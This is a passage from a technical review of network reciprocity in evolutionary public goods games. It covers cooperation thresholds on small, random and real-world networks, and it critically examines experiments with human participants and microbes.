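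A few eight-player networks show how much the ceiling of 30 allows. The third column gives the threshold for random groups with the same mean size in a population of eight, and payoffs are averaged:

| Network of eight players | Mean group size | Random groups | r*, pairwise comparison | r*, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two joined stars, three leaves each | 2.75 | 3.67 | 3.88 | 2.18 |
| Ring | 3 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 2.45 |
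| Star with seven leaves | 2.75 | 3.67 | 4.85 | 4 |
| Corners and edges of a cube | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Two teams of four, all linked across teams | 5 | 11.67 | 11.67 | 25 |
| Fully connected | 8 | none | none | none |

All of these except the last are among the 99 per cent. Of the six networks, only the ring and the joined stars favour cooperation at an r below the mean group size under death-birth updating, and none does under pairwise comparison.

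The two teams of four are an extreme case. Under death-birth updating, players compete only with their teammates. Two teammates both belong to the four groups hosted by the other team, and each also hosts a group containing the whole other team but no teammates. A cooperator therefore pays 5 units and gets back only r/5 more than a defecting teammate, so cooperators do better only when r exceeds 25. Since every group has five members, contributing raises a player's own payoff once r exceeds 5. With random groups, imitation would favour cooperation above r = 11.67. The threshold on this network is more than twice that, yet the network counts as supporting cooperation.

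The star's position in the ranking also suggests that low thresholds are rare. Under pairwise comparison, the star is in the top 0.97 per cent of the 11,117 eight-player networks, so about 99 per cent of them need an r of at least 4.85. Those with 15 links or fewer have a mean group size of at most 4.75, which is below their r*. The survey does not report how many networks have an r* below their mean group size, so it does not establish how common network reciprocity is.

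### "Self-reciprocity"

Wang and Su attribute the near-universal support to what they call self-reciprocity, in which a cooperator gets back r/G of each unit it contributes. They acknowledge that there may be no dilemma once r exceeds G, but reply that this return leads imitators to spread cooperation only if the network separates the groups, since cooperation fails on the fully connected network.

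This reply is correct, as the two teams of four illustrate. Teammates share four of their five groups, so four fifths of a cooperator's return gives it no advantage over its competitors. But the argument only explains why r* can be higher than G, not how cooperators could succeed when r is below G. For that, they must benefit more than their competitors from one another's contributions.

Self-reciprocity also makes the comparison with the donation game uneven, beyond the difference in group size. A donor gets nothing back from its own donation, however large b is, but in the public goods game a higher r increases both the benefit to others and the contributor's own return.

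The star lets us consider the two differences separately. In the donation game under death-birth updating, two competing leaves receive the same benefit from the hub, so a cooperating leaf always earns c less than a defecting one. If each link instead carries a two-player public goods game, a cooperating leaf gets back r/2 for the unit it contributes, so it earns more than a defecting leaf once r exceeds 2. This makes r* finite, even though the players still interact in pairs on the same network.

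Under pairwise comparison, the same change works on every connected network of three or more players. Wang and Su's condition for the donation game, with averaged payoffs, is

b × (T₂ − T₁) > c × T₁

where T₁ is the sum of meeting times over linked players and T₂ is the corresponding sum for players two steps apart, with the death-birth weights. In the two-player public goods game, b is r/2 and c is 1 − r/2, so the condition becomes

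r > 2T₁/T₂

This is always a finite number, even on the fully connected network, where the group game fails. So the contrast between 0 per cent and almost 100 per cent under this rule comes from the contributor's own return rather than from playing in groups. Wang and Su attribute the difference to how the two games count costs and benefits.

Group interaction has an added effect under death-birth updating because players share pots with their competitors, and triangles lower r*. On joined stars and large lattices, r* can be well below the group size. The small-network survey combines such cases with those in which a high r alone is enough to favor cooperation.

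### Random networks

In small networks, each group includes much of the population, so Wang and Su also examined three families of random networks with 100 players, averaging r* over 1,000 networks for each setting.

In the first family, every pair of players has the same chance of being linked. Raising that chance increases the mean degree, and r* rises with it. Larger groups account for only part of the increase. If everyone has the same degree, r*/G under pairwise comparison is (N − 1)/(N − G), which in a population of 100 is 1.04 for groups of five and 1.98 for groups of 50. As links are added, the network approaches the fully connected one, where r* is infinite.

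The second family consists of small-world networks, which start as a ring with two neighbours on either side of each player. Rewiring the links destroys triangles. Under death-birth updating, r* rises as the clustering coefficient falls. The regular-network formula gives an r* of 3.06 for the original ring, which has a clustering coefficient of 1/2, and 3.77 for a network of the same size and degree without triangles. Under pairwise comparison, clustering has little effect when payoffs are averaged and makes cooperation harder when they are added up.

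For the third family, Wang and Su grew networks as in the Barabási–Albert model, but each newcomer chose players with probability proportional to their degree raised to the power γ. Setting γ = 0 makes the choice random, γ = 1 gives the usual scale-free network, and higher values concentrate the links on a few hubs. As γ increases, r* first falls slightly and then rises, so moderately uneven networks favor cooperation most. This pattern is clearer under death-birth updating than under pairwise comparison, and it does not hold under birth-death updating.

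Birth-death updating probably differs because it reverses the influence of hubs. If payoffs don't matter, a strategy that starts at the hub of a nine-leaf star takes over with probability 1/2 under the other two rules but only 1/82 under birth-death updating, because the leaves keep replacing the hub's strategy with their own.

In sample networks with γ = 2, strong hubs hinder cooperation. The table gives r* under pairwise comparison with averaged payoffs; the values for regular networks come from the finite-population formula.

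| Network of 100 players | About 4 neighbours on average | About 8 neighbours on average |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 5.21 | 9.79 |
| Random links | 5.59 | 10.31 |
| Strong hubs (γ = 2) | 5.75 | 11.59 |

The mean group sizes are about 5 and 9, so every r* in the table is above them. Uneven degrees raise r* further, and the increase is larger when players have more neighbours.

### Four real networks

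The same calculation gives r* for networks observed in people and animals. Wang and Su used all three update rules, with payoffs both averaged and added up, which makes six values for each network. They report r* divided by the mean degree:

| Network | Members | r* divided by mean degree |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances among Gahuku–Gama tribes in New Guinea | 16 | 1.83 to 2.33 |
| Australian seventh-graders, linked by whom they would like to work with | 29 | 1.44 to 2.13 |
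| Food web of the Florida Everglades | 69 | 1.37 to 2.03 |
| Body contact among North American barn swallows | 17 | 1.58 to 2.24 |

Wang and Su suggest, based on these results, that public goods games could be a promising way to support cooperation in the real world. The donation game is much less favourable to cooperation on the same networks. For the tribes, it never favours cooperation under two of the update rules, and under death-birth updating it requires a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of at least 168.

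Mean degree understates group size, however, because a group also includes its host. The tribes have 7.25 neighbours on average, so the mean group size is 8.25. Their r* ranges from about 13.3 to 16.9, or from 1.61 to 2.05 times the mean group size. At these synergy factors, a contributor gets back between 1.6 and 2 units for each unit contributed, averaged over all places in all groups. There is therefore no dilemma on average, and the results are not evidence of network reciprocity among the tribes.

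Most of the excess comes from the small population. The average group contains half the tribes. If groups of this mean size formed at random among 16 players, the required r would be 15.97 under Wang and Szolnoki's finite-population formula. The alliance network lowers this value by 17 per cent in the best of the six cases and raises it by 6 per cent in the worst.

In the other three networks, r* is probably also above the mean group size. Even for the food web, which has the lowest ratio (1.37), this holds if members have more than 2.7 neighbours on average, as they almost certainly do in a web of 69 groups of species. Wang and Su note that all four networks are less favourable than regular ones with the same mean degree, and conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in these systems.

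### Comparison with the scale-free simulations

In the 2008 simulations with a cost per game, scale-free networks lowered the survival threshold from an r/G of about 0.7 to 0.5. But in the weak-selection results for pairwise comparison, networks with strong hubs have a higher r* than regular ones. The simulations and the weak-selection results differ in several assumptions.

The simulations summed payoffs, which helps hubs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Su find that strongly uneven networks hinder cooperation under pairwise comparison and death-birth updating even when payoffs are summed.

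Selection also works differently here than in the simulations, where nobody copied a poorer neighbour and a rich cooperating hub therefore kept its strategy while its neighbours came to copy it. Under weak selection with pairwise comparison, a hub that compares itself with a poorer neighbour copies it almost half the time. The hub's wealth therefore hardly protects its strategy, which it can lose long before its cooperating neighbours have made a difference.

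When two stars are joined, one with a cooperating hub and one with a defecting hub, the outcome under strong selection depends on whether the defecting hub's leaves or the cooperating hub changes strategy first. Weak selection averages over all the arrangements that chance produces. With eight leaves per hub and summed payoffs, r* under pairwise comparison is 1.99.

The two approaches also use different measures, the survival threshold and r*. Population size matters less, because the threshold for random groups of five is nearly the same with 100 players as with 1,000. Wang and Su's theory does not cover the split cost, which produced the lowest thresholds in the simulations. In their theory, a cooperator pays the full cost in every game.

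Wang and Su tested their results under stronger selection by simulating four of the random networks at selection strengths of up to 0.25. The predicted r* was accurate at 0.1 and slightly off at 0.25, and the ranking of the networks did not change. But on the square lattice, the usual noise level of K = 0.5 with added payoffs corresponds to a selection strength of 10 on their scale, 40 times the strongest they tried. Their tests therefore do not show how strong selection must be before hubs begin to help. In *Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games*, Svoboda and Chatterjee (2025) constructed networks that promote cooperation in the donation game over a range of selection strengths. Wang and Su's r* does not provide this guarantee for games played in groups.

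## Experiments with people and microbes

People in an experiment decide for themselves how to change strategy, instead of following a rule chosen by the modeller as in every model so far. Experiments can therefore test both whether a fixed network raises contributions and whether people copy neighbours who earn more, as most of the models assume.

### A public goods game on five networks

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) recruited people online to play in networks of 24, where everyone had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. They kept the rest and also earned 0.4 times the total contributed by themselves and their neighbours. Each neighbourhood is a group of six, so r/G = 0.4 and r = 2.4. Players saw what their neighbours contributed but not what those neighbours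 earned.

The five networks differed in how many of a player's neighbours were also neighbours of each other:

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups of six | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two separate halves, each joining two such groups | 0.80 | 3 |
| Ring of four nearly complete groups | 0.60 | 8 |
| The same ring with some links swapped | 0.41 | 4 |
| Random regular network | 0.09 | 4 |

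Contributions fell over the ten rounds in much the same way on all five networks. They did not differ significantly between networks in any round (the smallest P-value was 0.17), but with so few sessions per network, the test could have missed a modest difference.

Contributions also tended to stay high in sessions where they started high, although the network cannot have affected the first round. Suri and Watts think these initial differences explain an earlier result by Cassar, who found less cooperation on small-world networks than on rings or random networks in a two-player game. The difference was already about as large in the first 20 of the 80 rounds as on average.

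Network reciprocity was unlikely at this synergy factor anyway. In this game, a contributor contributes once and each player collects from a single pot, as in the simulations where only the hosted group counts. For that version, Flores and colleagues found that cooperators needed an r/G above 0.5 even on lattices with triangles, and r/G in this experiment was only 0.4.

If people copied the highest earner, as imitation theory assumes, the most clustered network would be the worst for cooperation. It consists of separate groups of six, and everyone in a group receives the same income from the pot, so whoever contributes least always earns most. Suri and Watts instead hypothesized that clustering would help, because people who contribute only when others do could encourage one another.

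### A game with overlapping pots

Shi, Romić and colleagues (2020), in *Freedom of choice adds value to public goods*, ran an experiment closer to the standard simulations. In it, 596 students in Kunming, China, played 50 rounds on one of three networks: a square lattice of 49 players, a random regular network with four neighbours each, or a random network where half the players had three neighbours and half had five. The groups overlapped as in the standard set-up, and r was 4 in every group.

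In the version with fixed contributions, players chose only whether to take part. Participants paid 5 units, divided equally among their pots. About half the players took part on all three networks. Participation drifted down on the lattice and up on the random regular network, and showed no trend on the third. Network shape may have caused these differences, but Shi and colleagues ran only two sessions of each set-up, and results varied considerably between sessions.

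We cannot tell whether the network affected the participation rate of one half, because Shi and colleagues did not run a version in which players' neighbours changed every round. The rate is similar to that in the low-noise simulations, where cooperators make up about half the players on the square lattice at r = 4. But according to Perc and colleagues, people also contribute about half of what they have in single-round games without any network.

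Their synergy factor was also almost equal to a theoretical threshold, the r* of 4.01 that the death-birth formula gives for a lattice of 49 players. A sharper test would compare values of r well below and well above the threshold. None of the experiments described here varied r in a game with overlapping pots, so they don't establish a survival threshold for human cooperators.

In a second version, players who took part could divide their 5 units among the pots as they liked. Participation jumped to more than 80 per cent on all three networks in the first round, before players could have known which neighbours were generous, so clusters of cooperators cannot explain the jump. In later rounds, players gave about half a unit more to a pot for each extra point it had returned to them in the previous round, although this accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation in contributions.

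Simulated cooperators usually have no such choice, since they contribute to every pot. But giving people a choice of groups does not always help everyone. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* reports an online experiment with 1,401 people in which the option to cooperate locally undermined global cooperation.

### The largest test, with games between pairs

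Most experiments on networks have used games between pairs. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, placed 625 people on a square lattice and 604 on an uneven network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Each round, players chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. In each pair, two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other payoff was zero.

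The two cooperation curves were nearly identical. Both started at around 60 per cent, dropped quickly to about 40 per cent, and then settled more slowly at around 30 per cent. The same people then played a control game in which their neighbours changed every round. Cooperation was low from the start of that game, which may partly reflect their experience in the first.

The models give different predictions for the lattice. In the notation of the two-player simulations, these payoffs correspond to b = 10/7, or about 1.43. Under pairwise comparison, cooperators on the square lattice survive only up to a b of about 1.1, so the observed decline is expected. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, however, the same payoffs favour cooperation, because the equivalent of b/c is 17/3, or about 5.67, which exceeds the number of neighbours per player (four).

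Simulations had predicted much more cooperation on the uneven network, mostly because simulated players copy rich hubs. Players in this experiment saw their neighbours' payoffs per link, which hides the hubs' wealth as averaging does in the simulations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an uneven network does not raise cooperation under these conditions, but it does not test imitation of rich hubs.

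### Stable cooperation when benefits are high

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had failed because their payoffs were too low for the number of neighbours. They tested the rule b/c > k directly. Players sat on a ring and could pay 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, making b/c equal to 2, 4 or 6. After each round, each player saw what every neighbour had done and earned.

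In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, arranged in a ring so that each had two neighbours, with b/c = 6. In seven sessions the players kept their places, and in six the experimenters reshuffled them every round. Cooperation stayed high when places were fixed and declined when they changed. The difference over the second half of the game was significant (P = 0.039), though 13 small sessions are not strong evidence on their own.

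The second experiment involved 1,163 people playing online, in sessions that averaged 24 players and lasted 15 rounds. It covered every combination of two, four or six neighbours with the three benefits. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game when b/c exceeded k and kept declining otherwise. Combinations with b/c equal to k had no more cooperation in the final round than those with b/c below k. Rand and colleagues also ran sessions with reshuffled places for the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, and cooperation declined in those sessions.

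These results bear more closely on public goods games than the word "pairs" suggests, because players had to treat all their neighbours alike. Suppose a player contributes one unit to a single pot shared with k neighbours. The net cost is 1 − r/G, and each neighbour gains r/G. In the game on the ring, the cost is kc and each neighbour gains b. The two games are the same, apart from the size of the payoffs, if

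r/G = b/(b + kc)

The condition b/c > k then becomes r/G > 1/2. The nine combinations translate as follows:

| Neighbours | Group size | r/G at b/c = 2 | r/G at b/c = 4 | r/G at b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Cooperation was stable in the three cases above 0.50. These cases had r = 2 and r = 2.25 in groups of three, and r = 3 in groups of five, all well below the group size. Of the experiments described here, this one provides the best evidence that a fixed network can sustain human cooperation where a mixed population cannot. The evidence applies to the game in which each player collects from one pot, not to the standard game with overlapping pots.

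Suri and Watts's game, at 0.40, is below this line. Rand and colleagues give its b/c as 2.67, which matches a contribution that benefits four neighbours. Players actually had five neighbours, which makes it 3.33. Both values are below the required 5.

Most other experiments without stable cooperation also did not meet the condition. One of them, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, found that cooperation declined to a low level on a lattice. Rand and colleagues calculated that its payoffs were equivalent to a b/c of 5.67, which is less than the number of neighbours each player had (eight).

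Two experiments met the condition but did not produce stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues discount the large test by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues because it had only one session on each network and its players were high-school students, who may have experimented more. In Kirchkamp and Nagel's experiment, b/c was 5 and some networks had four neighbours per player, but the experimenters did not tell players how payoffs worked. These explanations are plausible, but Rand and colleagues proposed them after the fact, and nobody has shown that the same experiments would have succeeded without those features.

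### Clusters and direct reciprocity

Rand and colleagues also measured clustering, as the average fraction of a cooperator's neighbours who cooperate minus the same fraction for a defector. This is the quantity d from the well-mixed calculation, expressed as a share of the neighbours. Clustering rose quickly and stayed above zero only when b/c exceeded k. In those cases, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

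So clusters formed and improved cooperators' payoffs, as network reciprocity requires. But people may have formed them through direct reciprocity, since a player on a fixed ring meets the same neighbours every round and can stop cooperating with those who defect. Like network reciprocity, direct reciprocity should work better when benefits are high and neighbours are few. Reshuffling the players prevents both lasting clusters and retaliation, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

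Rand and colleagues reply that earlier experiments also had fixed neighbours, yet cooperation declined. This shows that repetition alone is not enough at lower benefits, but not that it was unimportant at higher ones. They also suggest a simpler motive, that people are willing to cooperate as long as they do not lose by it. When b/c is above k, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to earn more than zero, which is what everyone earns if nobody cooperates. People with this motive would therefore continue to cooperate under exactly this condition.

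Learning from one's own payoffs can produce a similar pattern. In the simulations of *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, learners with two neighbours cooperated more on fixed networks than on reshuffled ones when b/c was 6, but not when it was 2. Experimental results that fit the rule b/c > k are therefore not evidence that people imitate successful neighbours.

Perc and colleagues caution that if experimenters recreate a model's incentives exactly, people may work out for themselves which choices are profitable. A successful experiment then shows that the mechanism can promote cooperation, but not that it does so in everyday life.

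### Do people copy neighbours who earn more?

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested directly whether players imitated their neighbours. They compared each player's next choice with the largest difference in payoff per link between cooperators and defectors in the neighbourhood, which players could see on the screen. This difference did not predict their choices.

The number of neighbours who had cooperated, together with the player's own last choice, predicted whether a player would cooperate. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. Among people who had just defected, the neighbours' behaviour mattered less, and more cooperation around them may even have made them slightly less likely to cooperate. The researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. When they randomly reassigned players' recorded choices to other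 positions on the network, the dependence on neighbours disappeared.

To test how people respond to their neighbours, Suri and Watts ran 30 sessions in which a computer played four of the 24 positions and contributed either everything or nothing in every round. Almost every person had exactly one of these artificial players as a neighbour. People gave more when the artificial players gave everything and less when they gave nothing. The effect was about as large in the separate groups of six as on the random network, which had fewer than a tenth as many triangles. Triangles made people's contributions more alike, but around selfish players as well as generous ones.

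The experimenters ran 20 more sessions to test whether generosity spreads, this time placing the four generous artificial players in two adjacent pairs. People next to two of them gave less than people next to only one had given in the earlier sessions, perhaps because so much generosity tempted them to contribute less. People two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given without any artificial players. Generosity therefore influenced direct neighbours but did not spread further.

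In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) went outside the laboratory and had 2,591 villagers in Honduras play ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Here too, an increase in what the others gave in one round raised a player's contribution in the next, almost one for one. Groups separated early into high and low contributors and rarely converged afterwards. If about 60 per cent of members gave more than average in the first few rounds, the group was very likely to end with high contributions.

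The groups in Honduras did not overlap, so the experiment does not test network reciprocity. The researchers mapped friendships in the villages and found that people with more friends contributed more, but those friendships did not determine who shared a pot.

### Why network shape may not matter to conditional cooperators

If people respond to their neighbours' choices rather than to their payoffs, a short calculation explains why such different networks can give the same result. Suppose everyone has k neighbours, and a person whose neighbours cooperate in proportion f cooperates in the next round with probability α + βf. Each cooperator is a neighbour to exactly k others, so the average of f over the whole population is always the overall share of cooperators, x, however they are arranged. The expected share in the next round is therefore

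α + βx

and, if β is below 1, it settles at α/(1 − β). Clusters and triangles do not enter the formula. The synergy factor matters only if it changes how willing people are to cooperate.

In Shi and colleagues' version with fixed contributions, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of players took part after a round in which none of their neighbours had, compared with about 60 per cent after a round in which all four had. If this share rises linearly with the number of neighbours who took part, participation would settle between 43 and 50 per cent on any network with four neighbours per player. This is close to the observed half, so network reciprocity would not be needed to explain it.

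In Honduras, by contrast, the response has a β close to 1. Contributions therefore don't tend strongly towards a common level, and groups can stay near the level where they started, whether high or low.

People do not follow the formula exactly. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people who have just cooperated respond more strongly to cooperating neighbours than people who have just defected do. If so, clusters of cooperators help sustain cooperation somewhat. On a network where the number of neighbours varies, players with more neighbours also influence more people. Neither effect requires cooperators to earn more than defectors.

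Conditional cooperation differs seriously from the imitation rule in the models. At a straight border on the square lattice, an imitating defector switches to cooperation because the cooperator opposite earns more. A conditional cooperator in the same place sees only one cooperator among its four neighbours and will probably keep defecting. The border may hold, but the cooperators' higher payoff would not push it forward.

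People also change their minds without a neighbour to copy. In simulations with pairwise comparison, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators never defects. In Rand and colleagues' second experiment, such players switched to defection in 14.1 per cent of rounds when b/c was at most k, and in 5.1 per cent when it was higher. Including these spontaneous switches in the theory raises the required b/c from 2 to 3.35 for two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 for four. The successful combinations still met those conditions.

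Networks have a clearer effect when people can change their links. Perc and colleagues describe an experiment in which 30 per cent of pairs could make or break a connection each round. Cooperation remained stable under this rule but declined on a fixed network and in a mixed population. People preferred to link to cooperators, and defectors began cooperating to attract partners. Models of fixed networks do not include this partner choice.

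### Why experiments on group size are a separate matter

In simulations of large overlapping groups, cooperators needed a lower r/G as groups grew. In 1994, Isaac, Walker and Williams compared groups of 4 and 10 people with groups of 40 and 100, and found that the larger groups provided the public good more efficiently. Their experiment does not test the simulation result, because each person belonged to only one group. There were no borders between cooperators and defectors on a network, and no neighbours who earned part of their income in other groups.

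If each member's return per unit contributed stays the same as groups grow, people in larger groups may also contribute more because each unit produces a larger total benefit.

In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) had the same people decide for groups of different sizes, from 40 down to 5. The return for full cooperation rose with the number of cooperators but levelled off at either 10 or 20 cooperators. The experimenters formed the groups at random and did not tell players the results until the end.

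Of the 107 people who made all the decisions, about half defected every time and fewer than a tenth cooperated every time. Cooperation rose with group size overall. In the fitted model, the odds that a person cooperated were about 1.8 times as high in a group of 40 as in a group of five. The limit on returns made no significant difference.

However, everyone began with the largest group and ended with the smallest about four months later. If people became less cooperative over time, the results would look the same. Players received no feedback, so they could not learn that others were defecting, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

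Pereda and colleagues report that studies still disagree on whether group size has a positive effect, a negative effect or none. A meta-analysis of 27 experiments found a mildly positive effect. Random or separate groups lack the lasting neighbourhoods on which network reciprocity depends, so even a firm answer would concern how people feel about contributing in large groups, not network reciprocity.

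### Microbes that share a public good

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to people and note that network reciprocity may still matter in microbiology. Microbes are closer to the models in one respect, because a cell that grows well leaves more descendants, which inherit its strategy and, on a solid surface, stay near it. Successful strategies can therefore spread locally without any cell having to observe its neighbours' payoffs.

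In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling studied bacteria that release iron-collecting molecules. Nearby cells can use the iron whether or not they make the molecules. The researchers mixed producers with non-producing mutants and compared groups founded by one strain with groups founded by two. Producers did better when each group came from a single strain, because their iron then went to other producers. This advantage was weaker when cells competed mainly within their own group. The same conflict arises in the network models, where neighbours both share pots and compete with each other.

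In 2013, David Van Dyken and colleagues compared yeast populations that expanded across a surface with populations that did not. Producer cells released an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell, so non-producers could use the broken-down sugar too. The share of producers fell in populations that did not expand but rose in colonies that did. The two types separated into sectors at the edge of the colony, and producer sectors overtook neighbouring non-producer sectors.

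This resembles the advance of a cluster in the lattice models, except that producers at the edge of a growing colony can spread into empty space. A sector that grows faster therefore gains territory without having to replace other cells, whereas cooperators on a full lattice can spread only by replacing defectors.

These experiments measured how common producer cells became, and neither result converts directly into a threshold in the synergy factor r. The released substance spreads gradually, so there is no fixed group of G cells that share it equally. Producing it slows a cell's growth, and its benefit depends on how much is already present. Researchers can change the amount of sugar or the density of cells, but they need a further model to convert either into a value of r.

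The linear game may also be the wrong comparison. In 2009, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden found that yeast producers and non-producers could coexist even in well-mixed cultures. About 99 per cent of the sugar that a producer released diffused away, but the remaining 1 per cent gave it an advantage when producers were rare, and additional sugar brought diminishing returns. In the linear game, the two types do not coexist in a large well-mixed population at any r. The survival of some producers in a structured colony therefore does not by itself show network reciprocity, because they might survive without the structure too.
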